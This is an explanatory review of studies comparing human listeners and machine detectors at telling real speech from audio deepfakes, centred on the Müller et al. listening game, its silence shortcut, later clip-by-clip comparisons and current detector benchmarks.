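# Human and machine detection of audio deepfakes: the listening game of Müller et al. (2022) and the studies that followed

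## How the listening game worked

*Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2022) describes an online game in which people and a machine detector judged the same speech clips as real or fake. The two were about equally accurate and did poorly on the same kinds of fake.

Two judges who are each right 80% of the time may misjudge the same clips or quite different ones, and a second opinion is much more useful when they misjudge different ones. The paper by Müller et al. appeared in October 2022 at an ACM workshop on detecting audio deepfakes. An earlier version by Müller, Markert and Williams (2021) has the same title but fewer players, and lists Karla Pizzi as Karla Markert.

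### Fake speech and how detectors score it

An audio deepfake is speech that a neural network has generated or altered and that can pass for a recording of a real person. Müller and colleagues use the term whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The speech researcher Simon King, in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), reserves it for content made to deceive.

Most such speech comes from text-to-speech (TTS) or voice conversion. A TTS system turns written text into speech. Mature commercial systems mostly do this in stages. A front end converts the text into a form that specifies how to say it, so that "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety nine". An acoustic model then predicts how the speech should sound, often as a spectrogram, a picture of the energy at each frequency over time. A waveform generator turns the prediction into audio. Voice conversion starts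 from a recording of one speaker and produces the same utterance in another speaker's voice. According to King, the techniques have steadily converged, and some systems can do both jobs.

A detector is a machine-learning model that labels a clip real or fake. *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) divides most detectors into a scoring function, which reduces the clip to a single number, and a decision rule, which labels the clip real if that number is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold lets fewer fakes through but rejects more genuine speech. King notes that current detectors sometimes label a real person's speech as fake, whatever the setting.

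Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by quoting the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector makes both mistakes equally often. Finding that threshold requires the true labels of the test clips, which nobody has in ordinary use. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, took a detector with an equal error rate of 0.21% on the data it was built for and ran it, with the threshold from that test, on In-the-Wild, a collection that includes deepfakes found in actual circulation. The detector rejected 78.7% of the real speech and accepted only 0.3% of the fakes. A threshold chosen afterwards for the new clips would have brought both error rates to 11.2%.

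A single accuracy figure would describe that detector badly, because the figure depends on the share of clips that are fake. If the detector's error rates on real and fake clips stayed the same, it would be right about 60% of the time on an even mix and about 97% of the time on a mix that was 96% fake. The same problem arises with people, since a listener who answers "fake" to everything scores 100% on fakes, 0% on real clips and 50% on an even mix. Accuracy therefore needs separate figures for real clips and fakes.

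Perception research separates response bias, a listener's leaning towards one answer, from sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of clip apart. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of fakes the listener calls fake, F is the share of real clips the listener calls fake, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A listener who is right on 84% of fakes and 84% of real clips has a d′ of about 2. A suspicious listener who catches 98% of fakes but also calls half of the real clips fake has about the same d′. On an even mix of real and fake clips, the first listener is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, although they tell real from fake about equally well.

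### One round, and who played

In each round, the player heard one clip and could replay it as often as they liked before pressing "Fake!" or "Authentic!". The detector classified the same clip, but the page hid its answer until the player had chosen. The page then showed the true label and the detector's answer, and the player could start another round or stop.

The setting favoured listeners in some ways. Players knew from the question that a clip might be fake, and they could replay it as often as they liked. They learned after each clip whether they had been right, so the game also trained them. But they had no known recording of the same speaker for comparison.

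The published analysis covers 472 people and 14,912 rounds, excluding anyone who played fewer than ten rounds. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), which reports a later run of the game, restates these totals. People played for as long as they wished, averaging about 32 rounds each, so a figure pooled over all rounds gives more weight to those who played more.

Players reported their age, their IT experience on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (expert), and whether they were native English speakers. Only 68 of the 378 players in the earlier version were native speakers, so most were judging clips in a second language. Players also tended to rate their IT experience highly, with 230 choosing 4 or 5 and only 21 choosing 1. They were not a random sample of any population, so the overall human score describes only this group.

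### The clips

All the clips came from ASVspoof 2019, a public collection of real and fake speech. Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019) built it to test defences for automatic speaker verification, which checks a caller's identity by voice. It is based on English recordings of 107 speakers (46 men and 61 women) made in a room with very little echo. The game used the "logical access" part, which contains TTS and voice conversion but no recordings replayed through loudspeakers.

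The collection is divided into training and evaluation splits, with different speakers in each. The training split has 2,580 real clips and 22,800 fakes from six systems, labelled A01 to A06. The game's clips came from the evaluation split, which has 7,355 real clips and 63,882 fakes from thirteen systems, labelled A07 to A19. Researchers call each of these systems an attack.

| Attack | Starts from | How it produces the sound |
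|---|---|---|
| A07 | Text | Conventional vocoder (a program that builds sound from a compact description), then a neural filter to make the result more natural |
| A08 | Text | Neural waveform model built for speed |
| A09 | Text | Conventional vocoder, in a system designed for mobile devices |
| A10 | Text | Tacotron 2, a neural TTS system, with a neural vocoder |
| A11 | Text | As A10, with a vocoder that needs no training |
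| A12 | Text | WaveNet, a neural waveform generator |
| A13 | Speech from a TTS product | Direct filtering of the waveform |
| A14 | Speech from a TTS product | Conventional vocoder |
| A15 | Speech from a TTS product | As A14, with WaveNet |
| A16 | Text | Joins snippets of real recordings; same algorithm as A04 |
| A17 | Human speech | Direct filtering of the waveform |
| A18 | Human speech | Vocoder driven by features from speaker recognition |
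| A19 | Human speech | Filters the original voice to resemble the target; same algorithm as A06 |

According to Wang and colleagues, eleven of the evaluation attacks are new to a detector trained on the training split, but A16 and A19 reuse training algorithms with different speakers' recordings. They also report that A16, A18 and A19 contain no neural network, so these three fall outside the game's own definition of a deepfake. The other attacks represent the speech technology of about 2019.

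### Two detectors and a moving threshold

Müller and colleagues trained two detectors on the training split alone. The simpler one is a three-layer bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) with 256 hidden neurons, which takes spectrograms as input. An LSTM is a neural network that processes a sequence step by step while keeping a memory of earlier steps, and a bidirectional one does this both forwards and backwards. During training, dropout switched off a random 10% of the units at a time, a standard precaution against memorising the examples.

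The second detector, RawNet2, takes the raw waveform as input. *End-to-end anti-spoofing with RawNet2* (Tak, Patino and colleagues, 2020) adapted it from speaker recognition to detecting fake speech. This version takes about four seconds of audio, or 64,000 samples, cutting longer clips and repeating shorter ones. A bank of filters first splits the sound into frequency bands. Tak and colleagues fixed these filters in advance because learning them from only six training attacks led to overfitting. Stacks of convolutional layers then pick out short-lived patterns, a recurrent layer combines these into one description of the whole clip, and the output layer gives one value for "real" and one for "fake". For the game, Müller and colleagues also cut the silence from the start and end of each clip before passing it to RawNet2, since the length of that silence can reveal whether the clip is real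 or fake.

Müller et al. describe RawNet2 as state of the art, but all three variants that Tak and colleagues tested did worse over the whole evaluation split than a simpler detector with hand-designed features. One variant had an equal error rate of 4.66%, compared with 3.50% for the simpler detector and 0.22% for the best entry in the 2019 challenge. RawNet2's strength was detecting A17, the attack that most other detectors missed. It was a respectable opponent for the players, but its results don't show everything that machine detectors could do in 2021.

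Both detectors produced a score, so both needed a threshold. Müller and colleagues continually recomputed it from all rounds played so far, by any player, rather than fixing it beforehand. They reasoned that people learn individually, while a deployed system could use data from every round.

Adjusting the threshold with correct answers gives the machine information no single player has. An average player got feedback on about 32 clips, while the threshold was eventually based on thousands, from the same attacks the detector was facing. The advantage is limited to the threshold, and moving it doesn't change how the detector ranks clips by suspicion. But the In-the-Wild experiment by Zhou and Wang shows how much the threshold can matter. A fixed threshold would probably have hurt the game's detectors less, because their training and test clips came from the same collection. Even so, the machine's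 accuracy in the game is that of a detector repeatedly adjusted with correct answers, which users don't have when they run a detector on unlabelled calls or recordings.

### How the game chose its fakes

Each round had an even chance of offering a real clip. When it was to be a fake, the game first picked an attack and then a random clip from that attack. It did not pick attacks equally often. Attack i had the weight

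w = 1 − acc / (1 + 0.03),

where acc is the share of that attack's clips that players had so far recognised as fake. The small constant keeps the weight above zero even for an attack that everyone spots. Müller and colleagues introduced the rule because some attacks were trivial (players recognised A13 more than 99% of the time) and playing them repeatedly would have taught the researchers little.

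The game draws an attack that players spot 55% of the time about twelve times as often as one they spot 99% of the time. The first gets a weight of 1 − 0.55/1.03 = 0.466, and the second gets 1 − 0.99/1.03 = 0.039.

This lowers human accuracy pooled over all fakes. If these two were the only attacks, drawing them equally often would give a pooled accuracy of 77%, while the rule would give about 58%, even if listeners detected each attack equally well in both cases. With thirteen attacks, the size of the distortion depends on how their difficulty is spread, but pooled accuracy is still lower. The rule also affects the comparison between real and fake clips. By Müller and Choong's later count, players scored 72.7% on real clips and 72.9% on fakes. These scores are nearly equal partly because of which fakes the game played, and players would have scored higher on fakes with an equal mix of attacks.

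The rule also biases the pooled comparison between people and the detector. The weights depend only on human errors, so the game more often chose attacks that people found hard, whether or not the detector found them hard too. Accuracy for each attack separately is largely unaffected, because within an attack the game chose clips at random and gave the same clip to the person and the detector. The easy attacks were played in fewer rounds, so their figures are less precise.

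## What the 2021 and 2022 versions of the paper found

The first version of the paper, a July 2021 preprint, reached a different conclusion from the final one. It covered 200 players and about 8,970 rounds, and used the BiLSTM as the detector. The BiLSTM was more accurate than people on 12 of the 13 attacks. A17, a voice conversion system, was hard for the BiLSTM to detect, while A10, a TTS system, was hard for people. A summary on Müller's website, *Deepfake Detection*, describes the result as "a clear advantage" for AI.

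An intermediate version covered 378 players, and the final one covered 472. By then Müller and colleagues had switched to RawNet2 and removed silence from its input. They now concluded that people and the machine performed similarly and struggled with the same attacks. If so, a human listener would help little with the fakes a detector missed.

### How silence gave the fakes away

Silence was removed because it was a shortcut, an accidental feature of a dataset that gives away the label. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) found that real clips in ASVspoof 2019 have much longer silences at the start and end than many of the fakes. People recording a sentence usually pause before and after speaking. Developers of TTS systems tend to trim these silences from their training data, because gaps of arbitrary length make training harder, so the systems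 produce speech with little silence around it.

In the evaluation split, silence length is a strong clue for attacks A07 to A16, all of which start from text or from the output of a TTS product. It helps little with A17, A18 and A19, which convert recordings of real people and keep their pauses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, found the same difference between TTS and voice conversion when they measured the share of each clip that was silent.

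Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues tested how well the length of the opening silence alone could distinguish real clips from fake ones. They trained a small neural network on just that length, in seconds, for each clip. It reached an equal error rate of 15.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

They then trained full detectors with and without the silence at the ends of the clips. One was a BiLSTM built like the one in the game. All of them became much worse without the silence:

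| Detector | Equal error rate with silence | Equal error rate after trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| Convolutional network with recurrent layers | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| BiLSTM | 8.3% | 27.3% |
| RawNet2 | 3.6% | 15.5% |

In another test, they trained a BiLSTM on the original clips and trimmed the silence from only the test clips. The model's equal error rate rose from 7.4% to 35.3%, so it depended heavily on the silence.

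The shortcut probably explains part of the 2021 result. The BiLSTM could use silence to recognise A10 but not A17, and A10 was hard for people. At least some of the difference between human and machine weaknesses may therefore have come from how the dataset was assembled.

However, trimming silence removes legitimate evidence along with the misleading clue. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues point out that recorded silence includes faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a TTS system may not reproduce. Zhang and colleagues tested the amount of silence and its content separately, and found that the amount mattered more for detecting TTS and the content for detecting voice conversion. Trimming may also leave part of the misleading clue in place, because it removes silence only from the ends of a clip, and TTS systems also handle pauses inside a sentence differently from people.

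### The final results

With the shortcut available, the detector in the final paper was right 95% of the time, and people were right 80% of the time. Müller and colleagues give no overall accuracy for the detector without the shortcut. They compare people and RawNet2 on each of the thirteen attacks and on the real clips, and report that the two differed by an average of 9.876 percentage points, regardless of which did better, a difference they call small.

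Two advanced text-to-speech systems, A10 and A12, were hard for both people and the detector, with accuracies of about 50 to 60%. A09, A13 and A16 were easy for both, with accuracies above 95%. The exception was A07, which was difficult for the detector but much less so for people.

Müller and colleagues suggest that A07 was hard for the machine because it uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one neural network generates examples while a second, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first is trained to produce examples that the second misclassifies as real. This training might remove the traces that a detector uses and leave those that people hear. They ran no experiment to test this idea.

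Some evidence counts against it. In A07 a conventional vocoder produces the speech, and the GAN only filters the result. Wang and colleagues ran two simple baseline detectors on the same attack. One had an equal error rate of 12.9%, but the other made no errors, so the GAN had not removed every trace that a machine could use. However, the clips were untrimmed, so silence may have helped the detectors. A proper test would compare the same TTS system with and without the GAN filter, using trimmed clips.

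### How similar the accuracy was

An average gap of ten points is substantial, since a judge who is right 90% of the time makes half as many mistakes as one who is right 80% of the time. The figure doesn't show whether people or the detector did better overall. If people averaged 80% across the fourteen categories, the detector could have averaged anything from about 70% to about 90%.

The silence experiments suggest roughly where RawNet2 might fall in that range. With silence trimmed, its equal error rate of 15.5% corresponds to an accuracy of 84.5%, and the BiLSTM's 27.3% to about 73%. The players' 80% lies between the two, so whether people beat the machine seems to depend on which detector they play against. The comparison is approximate because difficult attacks came up more often in the game than in the evaluation split, and RawNet2's results varied considerably between training runs.

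The human figure is uncertain too. Müller and Choong restate the detector's score as 95.5% and give people's accuracy in the same study as 72.8%. Müller and colleagues don't explain how they calculated 80%. They may have averaged over attacks instead of rounds, which would raise the figure because players heard hard attacks more often. Players also reached 80% accuracy after some practice.

Müller and colleagues don't say whether they removed the silence from the players' clips, as they did from RawNet2's input. If players heard the full clips, they had information that the detector lacked. They may not have used it, since people don't normally notice differences in silence, but they could have learned to, because the game told them the right answer after every clip.

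Müller and colleagues advise "a certain degree of caution" about comparisons between people and AI, because detectors in earlier work had relied on shortcuts. Their own comparison removes one known shortcut from one detector. This is reasonable evidence that the detector's 15-point lead on audio with silence overstated its advantage, but it doesn't establish that people and the detector were equally accurate.

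### Whether they missed the same fakes

The evidence for shared weaknesses is also limited, mainly because it consists of averages for each attack. Suppose that people and the detector each misjudge 45% of A10 clips. Both would be wrong on 45% of the clips if they misjudged the same ones, on about 20% if their errors were independent, and on none if they misjudged different ones. Their accuracy for A10 would be the same in all three cases. People and the detector judged the same clips, so a clip-by-clip comparison was possible, but the paper doesn't include one.

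Players also did better than chance on A10 and A12, although their accuracy was only 50 to 60%. By Müller and Choong's count, they called about 27% of real clips fake. If they called 55% of A10 clips fake, their d′ for that attack was about 0.7, compared with about 1.2 for the game as a whole. A detector with the same accuracy on A10 could be better or worse than the players at telling it from real speech, depending on how many real clips it called fake.

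There is still a fairly good case that A10 is hard for both people and machines to detect, because Wang and colleagues had found the same thing with other listeners and other detectors. They asked 1,145 people to imagine working in a bank's call centre and to rate clips from 1 (certainly a machine) to 10 (certainly a person). A10's ratings differed only marginally from those for real speech. The team's two baseline detectors had equal error rates of 15.2% and 19.0% on A10, among the highest for any attack.

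Listeners easily recognised two other attacks in the same tests, A13 and A17, but one baseline detector had an equal error rate of 26.2% on A13 and 19.6% on A17. In the 2022 game, however, A13 was among the easiest attacks for RawNet2 to detect. The overlap between human and machine weaknesses therefore varies with the detector.

Müller and colleagues changed both the detector and the handling of silence between the 2021 and 2022 versions. A17 was the machine's weak spot in 2021 but is not among the attacks they describe as hard for it in 2022. Trimming the silence is unlikely to be the reason, since the length of the silence had never revealed A17 as fake. The switch to RawNet2 is a better explanation, because Tak and colleagues had reported that it achieved the second-best result then known on that attack.

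For A10, however, trimming may well have created some of the similarity. Zhang and colleagues found that removing silence sharply raised error rates for end-to-end neural TTS, A10's type, even after they retrained the detectors. People and RawNet2 both did well on A16, but RawNet2 had trained on fakes from the same algorithm, so its success shows only that it could recognise a familiar system, whereas people found A16 easy without such training.

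### The comparison with video

Müller and colleagues contrast their result with the "super-human" performance of detectors for images and video, but one of the video studies they cite didn't find this. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*, showed real and fake videos to 15,016 participants and found that people and the leading detector were similarly accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. Müller and colleagues summarise the study correctly in their review of earlier work, but later cite it as evidence that AI is superior.

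Groh and colleagues also found that participants who could see the detector's prediction were more accurate than either people or the detector alone. But a wrong prediction often made the participants less accurate.

Müller and colleagues also cite *Deepfake detection: humans vs. machines* (Korshunov and Marcel, 2020), which compared people with two detectors on 60 real and 60 fake videos. The detectors, trained on other collections, struggled with fakes that people found very easy. In both studies, people and machines had different weaknesses with video, as they did with audio in the 2021 version of Müller and colleagues' paper.

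The evidence that machines detect deepfakes better than people do is stronger for still images. *Is this real?* compared people with a detector on images of faces and on videos. The detector did far better on the images, where people were no better than chance, but people were more accurate on the videos. Rössler and colleagues, whom Müller and colleagues also cite, had found in 2019 that the machine did better than people, especially on low-quality images. It would therefore not have been unusual in 2022 for audio detectors to only match people. The claim that people and detectors failed on the same material was more unusual.

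### Which players did better

TTS fooled players more than voice conversion or the joining of recorded snippets did. These groups are broad but contain few systems, and the snippet group contains only A16. Results also varied widely within TTS, with players recognising more than 95% of A09 clips but only about 50 to 60% of A10 and A12 clips. The result describes this set of systems from around 2019 and may not hold for TTS and voice conversion in general.

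Native English speakers, 105 of the 472 players, did slightly better than the rest. Accuracy fell steadily with age. Müller and colleagues suggest this is because younger people have more experience with digital media, or because older people hear less of the high-frequency sound where synthetic speech often has flaws. They didn't test players' hearing, so they can't tell these explanations apart. Self-rated IT experience made no difference.

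Among people who played at least 20 rounds, accuracy rose with practice from 67% in the first ten rounds to 80% in the next ten, then levelled off. Weaker players giving up can't explain the rise, because the same people played both sets of rounds. About half of the clips were real, so a typical player had heard only about five fakes after ten rounds. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to how the real recordings in this collection sounded, which would help less with recordings from elsewhere.

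## People and detectors tested on the same clips in other studies

Two later studies also gave people and detectors the same clips, but never told listeners whether their answers were right. In the first, the detector did better or worse than the listeners depending on its training data. The second compared errors clip by clip, which the 2022 paper did not do, and found that people and detectors mostly misjudged different clips.

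### One voice and one speech generator

Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) recruited 529 people online for *Warning*, 281 to judge English clips and 248 to judge Mandarin ones. In each language, the real clips came from one woman reading sentences aloud. The fakes were the same sentences in her voice, generated by VITS, a neural text-to-speech system trained on her other recordings. Because the speaker and words were the same, listeners could judge only by how the speech sounded.

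About half of the participants heard 20 clips one at a time and labelled each one real or fake. They correctly labelled 73.0% of the fakes and 67.8% of the real clips, which gives a d′ of about 1.1, slightly below the 1.2 for players of the 2022 game. Their accuracy did not improve over the 20 clips, unlike that of the game's players, who saw the right answer after each clip. Replaying a clip or taking longer did not help.

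The other participants heard 20 pairs, each with a real and a fake version of the same sentence, and picked the fake correctly 85.6% of the time. Part of this increase comes from the format, because a listener who knows that exactly one clip is fake only has to decide which sounds more suspicious. The expected score on pairs is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion, which gives about 78% for a d′ of 1.1. The remaining eight points or so may come from hearing the same words spoken both ways, which people can rarely do outside an experiment.

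Half of each group first heard five examples of fakes. This raised their scores by about 3.8 points, on a scale that took confidence into account. A correct answer scored between 50 (for a pure guess) and 100 (for complete certainty), and a wrong answer between 50 and 0. Some of the gain could therefore come from greater confidence in correct answers rather than more correct answers. English and Mandarin listeners did about equally well.

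### How training data decided who won

Mai and colleagues compared listeners with detectors using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of real clips wrongly flagged at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real clip. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. A listener's suspicion score for a clip combined their answer with their confidence in it.

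| Judge | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Listeners without examples | 73.8% |
| Listeners who had heard five fakes | 75.5% |
| Detectors trained on the same voices and VITS | 100% |
| Detectors trained on other data | 25.3% |
| Average of many listeners' answers, without examples | 95.5% |
| Average of many listeners' answers, with examples | 94.0% |

All the detectors had the same design, a convolutional network that analyzes how a clip's energy is spread over frequency and time. Mai and colleagues trained one pair, an English detector and a Mandarin one, on further recordings of the two women and on VITS fakes of their voices. For the other pair, they used an English detector already trained on ASVspoof data and trained a Mandarin one on a separate Mandarin collection.

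A score of 25.3% is well below chance. The second pair usually ranked real clips as more suspicious than fakes. Reversing every answer would have given 74.7%, about as good as a listener, so these detectors responded to a difference between real and fake speech but scored it in the wrong direction. That can happen if some quality of the sound is typical of fakes in one collection and of real recordings in another. A user without labelled clips could not tell that the answers needed reversing.

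The same detector design therefore beat listeners by about 25 points in the first comparison and lost to them by about 50 in the second. Mai and colleagues consider the second comparison fairer because their listeners were unlikely to know the two voices. But the first is also relevant, since a company defending its phone lines can train its detector on the output of current speech generators.

To isolate the effect of training data, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, trained a newer detector separately on eight collections, kept all other settings the same, and tested each version on clips from social media. Equal error rates ranged from 27.7% to 49.4%, which is little better than chance. Mai and colleagues' listeners misjudged about 30% of single clips. If people did equally well on the social media clips, the best version of the detector would roughly match them.

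The study provides little evidence on whether people and detectors make the same errors. The first pair of detectors separated real from fake clips perfectly, so there were no errors to compare with the listeners'. The second pair often flagged real speech as fake, while listeners misjudged real and fake clips about equally often. The study also used only one speech generator, so it can't show whether the same generators are hard for both people and detectors.

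The most encouraging result came when Mai and colleagues averaged the answers of roughly a dozen or more listeners for each clip, which was nearly as good as the best detectors. Averaging doesn't cancel mistakes that most listeners share, so few clips can have fooled most of them. Mai and colleagues recommend crowdsourcing as a stopgap, which could work for a suspicious recording online but not during a phone call.

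### Three collections and three listeners per clip

Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, tested 1,212 people in the United States, all native English speakers without hearing problems. Each heard 20 clips from one of three collections:

- WaveFake has one real speaker, the same woman as in Mai and colleagues' English test, and fakes from six types of speech generator.
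- ASVspoof 2021 has many unfamiliar speakers, fakes from more than 100 systems, and audio compression that loses some detail.
- FakeAVCeleb has celebrities' voices from YouTube and fakes from a single voice-cloning tool.

Three people judged each clip, and Warren and colleagues took the majority answer as the human verdict. They then trained four types of detector, including RawNet2 and a newer one built on a large pre-trained speech model, separately for each collection, keeping the survey clips out of the training data. For WaveFake and FakeAVCeleb, the training data included fakes from the same generators as the survey clips. Warren and colleagues report only the combined result of the four detectors, so one weak detector could have lowered it.

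| Collection | Single listeners | Majority of three | Four detectors combined | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveFake | 65% | 70% | 74% | 8% |
| ASVspoof 2021 | 71% | 76% | 78% | 6% |
| FakeAVCeleb | 81% | 86% | 74% | 3% |

The detectors did better than people on two collections and worse on the third. On the first two, they beat the majority vote of three listeners by only two to four points, but beat a single listener by seven to nine. Whether people and machines count as equally accurate therefore depends partly on how many people judge each clip.

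Voting helped less here than averaging did in the earlier study. If the three listeners had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been correct about 72%, 80% and 91% of the time. The actual scores are lower, so some clips must have been hard for people in general.

### Why listeners leaned towards "human"

Majority votes were right on 77% of real clips but 62% of fakes in WaveFake, on 85% and 67% in ASVspoof 2021, and on 97% and 76% in FakeAVCeleb. Listeners in all three groups leaned towards answering "human", whereas Mai and colleagues' listeners had leaned slightly towards "fake".

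The wording may explain part of this difference. Mai and colleagues told participants that they would be looking for fakes. Warren and colleagues asked whether each clip was human or computer generated, and deliberately avoided the word "deepfake" because of its stigma. The WaveFake clips use the same real voice as the earlier English test, which makes the two results useful to compare. Sensitivity was about the same in both studies, with a d′ of roughly 1, but the listeners were biased in opposite directions. But the fakes came from different generators, and one figure is for votes and the other for individuals, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

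Warren and colleagues also asked participants whether anything they heard had affected their decision, and coded about 21,000 usable replies. Tone, rhythm and emotion were the most common specific reasons, making up 22% of the coded reasons. Another 35% were general impressions that a voice sounded robotic or natural.

Some participants relied on mistaken ideas about what computers can do. They took a foreign accent, a speech disorder, an audible breath or background laughter as proof that a speaker was human. Breathing was especially convincing, although fakes can contain it too. Listeners also attributed flaws in fakes to a poor microphone or a newsreader's flat delivery.

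### Whether people and detectors misjudged the same clips

For ASVspoof 2021, Warren and colleagues give the full clip-by-clip comparison between the majority votes and the combined detectors:

| Clips | Both right | Only people right | Only detectors right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 fakes | 977 | 170 | 447 | 106 |
| 1,700 real clips | 1,077 | 375 | 140 | 108 |

People missed 553 fakes and raised 248 false alarms on real speech, while the detectors missed 276 fakes and raised 483 false alarms. Both had a d′ of about 1.5, so they were about equally good at telling real from fake, but people tended to call clips real and the detectors tended to call them fake. The detectors' tendency depends on their thresholds.

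If their errors were unrelated, people and detectors would have missed about 90 of the same fakes and wrongly flagged about 70 of the same real clips. The actual numbers were 106 and 108. People and detectors therefore were slightly more likely than chance to miss the same fakes, and more clearly so to flag the same real clips, but most of their errors were on different clips. In the other two collections, the share of clips that both got wrong was also close to what chance would give.

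People could have helped with the clips that the detectors got wrong. They correctly identified 62% of the fakes that the detectors missed, not far below their 67% for all fakes, and 78% of the real clips that the detectors wrongly flagged. Participants often described the fakes that only people caught as robotic or poor in quality. They mentioned signs of life, such as breathing, more often for fakes that both people and detectors missed than for those that only people missed.

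The comparison is less favourable to people in *Detection of Deepfake Environmental Audio*, a 2024 study of environmental sounds rather than speech. Listeners correctly recognised 71% of the real recordings that a detector had called fake, but only 49% of the fakes it had missed, which is no better than guessing.

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) presents Warren and colleagues' conclusion as different from that of Müller and colleagues, who concluded in 2022 that people and detectors fail on similar attacks. The two studies measured different things. Müller and colleagues compared average accuracy for each attack, while Warren and colleagues compared individual clips and did not break the results down by attack.

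The findings are not entirely independent, though. If people and detectors both struggled with fakes from the same systems, more of their errors would fall on the same clips. ASVspoof 2021 had 106 shared misses, compared with the 90 expected by chance. This small excess suggests that any shared weakness was slight for those fakes and detectors.

Other differences in design could have affected the results. The game's feedback and "Fake!" button could change how readily people suspect a clip, and its older clips lacked the compression in ASVspoof 2021. Müller et al. compared individual players with one detector, while Warren and colleagues compared votes with four detectors combined. Warren and colleagues' study is the better test of whether people and detectors get the same clips wrong, because it counts errors clip by clip, but it cannot rule out that fakes from particular systems are hard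 for both.

### How detectors handle unseen systems now

The detectors in these studies are now out of date. They were very bad at detecting fakes from speech generators whose output was not in their training data. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 0.83% on familiar generators and 24.84% on eight newer TTS systems. Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Speech DF Arena*, tested 15 detectors on 14 collections. One had an equal error rate of 0.2% on ASVspoof 2019, which it was trained on, and 46% on a collection with fakes from more recent TTS systems.

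The best detectors have since improved. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teffic-Audio*, reached an equal error rate of 1.5% over the same 14 collections, using one threshold for all of them. The best openly available detector in the 2025 comparison had a rate of 15.7%. For training, Lin and colleagues drew fakes evenly from many generators, added more real speech, and distorted half of the clips with effects such as noise, echo, compression and gaps in transmission. The same network trained on a plain mixture of fake-speech collections had an error rate of 7.2%.

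Some of this success was on test collections whose official training parts were in the detector's training data. ASVspoof 5 is a stricter test because its training and test attacks do not overlap (*A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5*, 2026). Lin and colleagues' detector had an equal error rate of 1.4% there, although its other training data may have included speech from similar generators. A detector described in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an error rate of 3.6% over all the ASVspoof 5 test attacks, with rates for individual attacks ranging from 0.5% to 7.7%.

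Some commercial detectors also do well on current generators. The company Podonos tests detectors on 4,524 English clips, half of them real and half from about 25 current TTS and voice-cloning systems. It keeps the labels secret. It also uses each detector's own threshold, so the results reflect ordinary use better than an equal error rate does. In October 2026, 13 of 28 systems were right at least 95% of the time, and the top two made three errors each. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), who work for the company that made the top two, report these figures in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. Podonos did the scoring, but most vendors ran their own detectors and sent in the answers.

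Older models fail the same test. In Podonos' earlier release, *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, a RawNet2 trained on ASVspoof 2019 was right 50.7% of the time, and a detector of the type Mai and colleagues used classified every clip as fake. The test is limited, however, because all the real speech comes from three well-known public collections, which the newer detectors may have been trained on, and because no people judged the clips.

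Fakes that circulate online are a harder test, because platforms compress and re-encode the audio. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), the best commercial detector was right on 89% of audio clips that had circulated in 2024, though the way the researchers labelled the audio probably inflated the detectors' scores. Li and colleagues tested eleven published detectors on social media clips in 14 languages from seven platforms, and all eleven had equal error rates of 40 to 50%. They did not test the leading commercial detectors or Lin and colleagues' detector, which had an error rate of only 1.3% on In-the-Wild, but that collection is older and entirely in English.

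## The game repeated with newer synthetic voices

In 2025 and 2026, Nicolas Müller ran the listening game again, this time with Wei Herng Choong and with speech from newer generators. Their paper, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, appeared in May 2026. On the study's web page, *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes (2026)*, Müller and Choong say they kept the interface and the rule of playing harder fakes more often so the two runs could be compared.

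| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Judgments | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Speech generators | 13 | 138 |
| Minimum rounds per player | 10 | 5 |
| People's accuracy on fakes | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| People's accuracy on real clips | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Detector's accuracy, as given in 2026 | 95.5% | 94.5% |

People recognised fakes almost as well as before, but were much worse at recognising real speech. Müller and Choong call this a "skepticism shift" and argue that listeners have come to distrust real voices but are no worse at hearing the flaws in fake ones.

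### Which fakes were hard

Players did worst on fakes from commercial services such as ElevenLabs and Resemble AI, recognising 61.3% of them. They did second worst on fakes from autoregressive models, recognising 65.9%. These models build speech from a sequence of short coded units, predicting each unit from the ones before it, much as a chatbot predicts words.

The easiest types to spot were flow-matching models (76.8%), which learn to turn random noise into speech, and sequence-to-sequence models (75.4%). Sequence-to-sequence models are an older design that includes Tacotron 2, the system behind A10. But players in the first run recognised only 50 to 60% of A10's fakes. Listeners may have become better at spotting such speech, or the versions in the second run may have been poorer.

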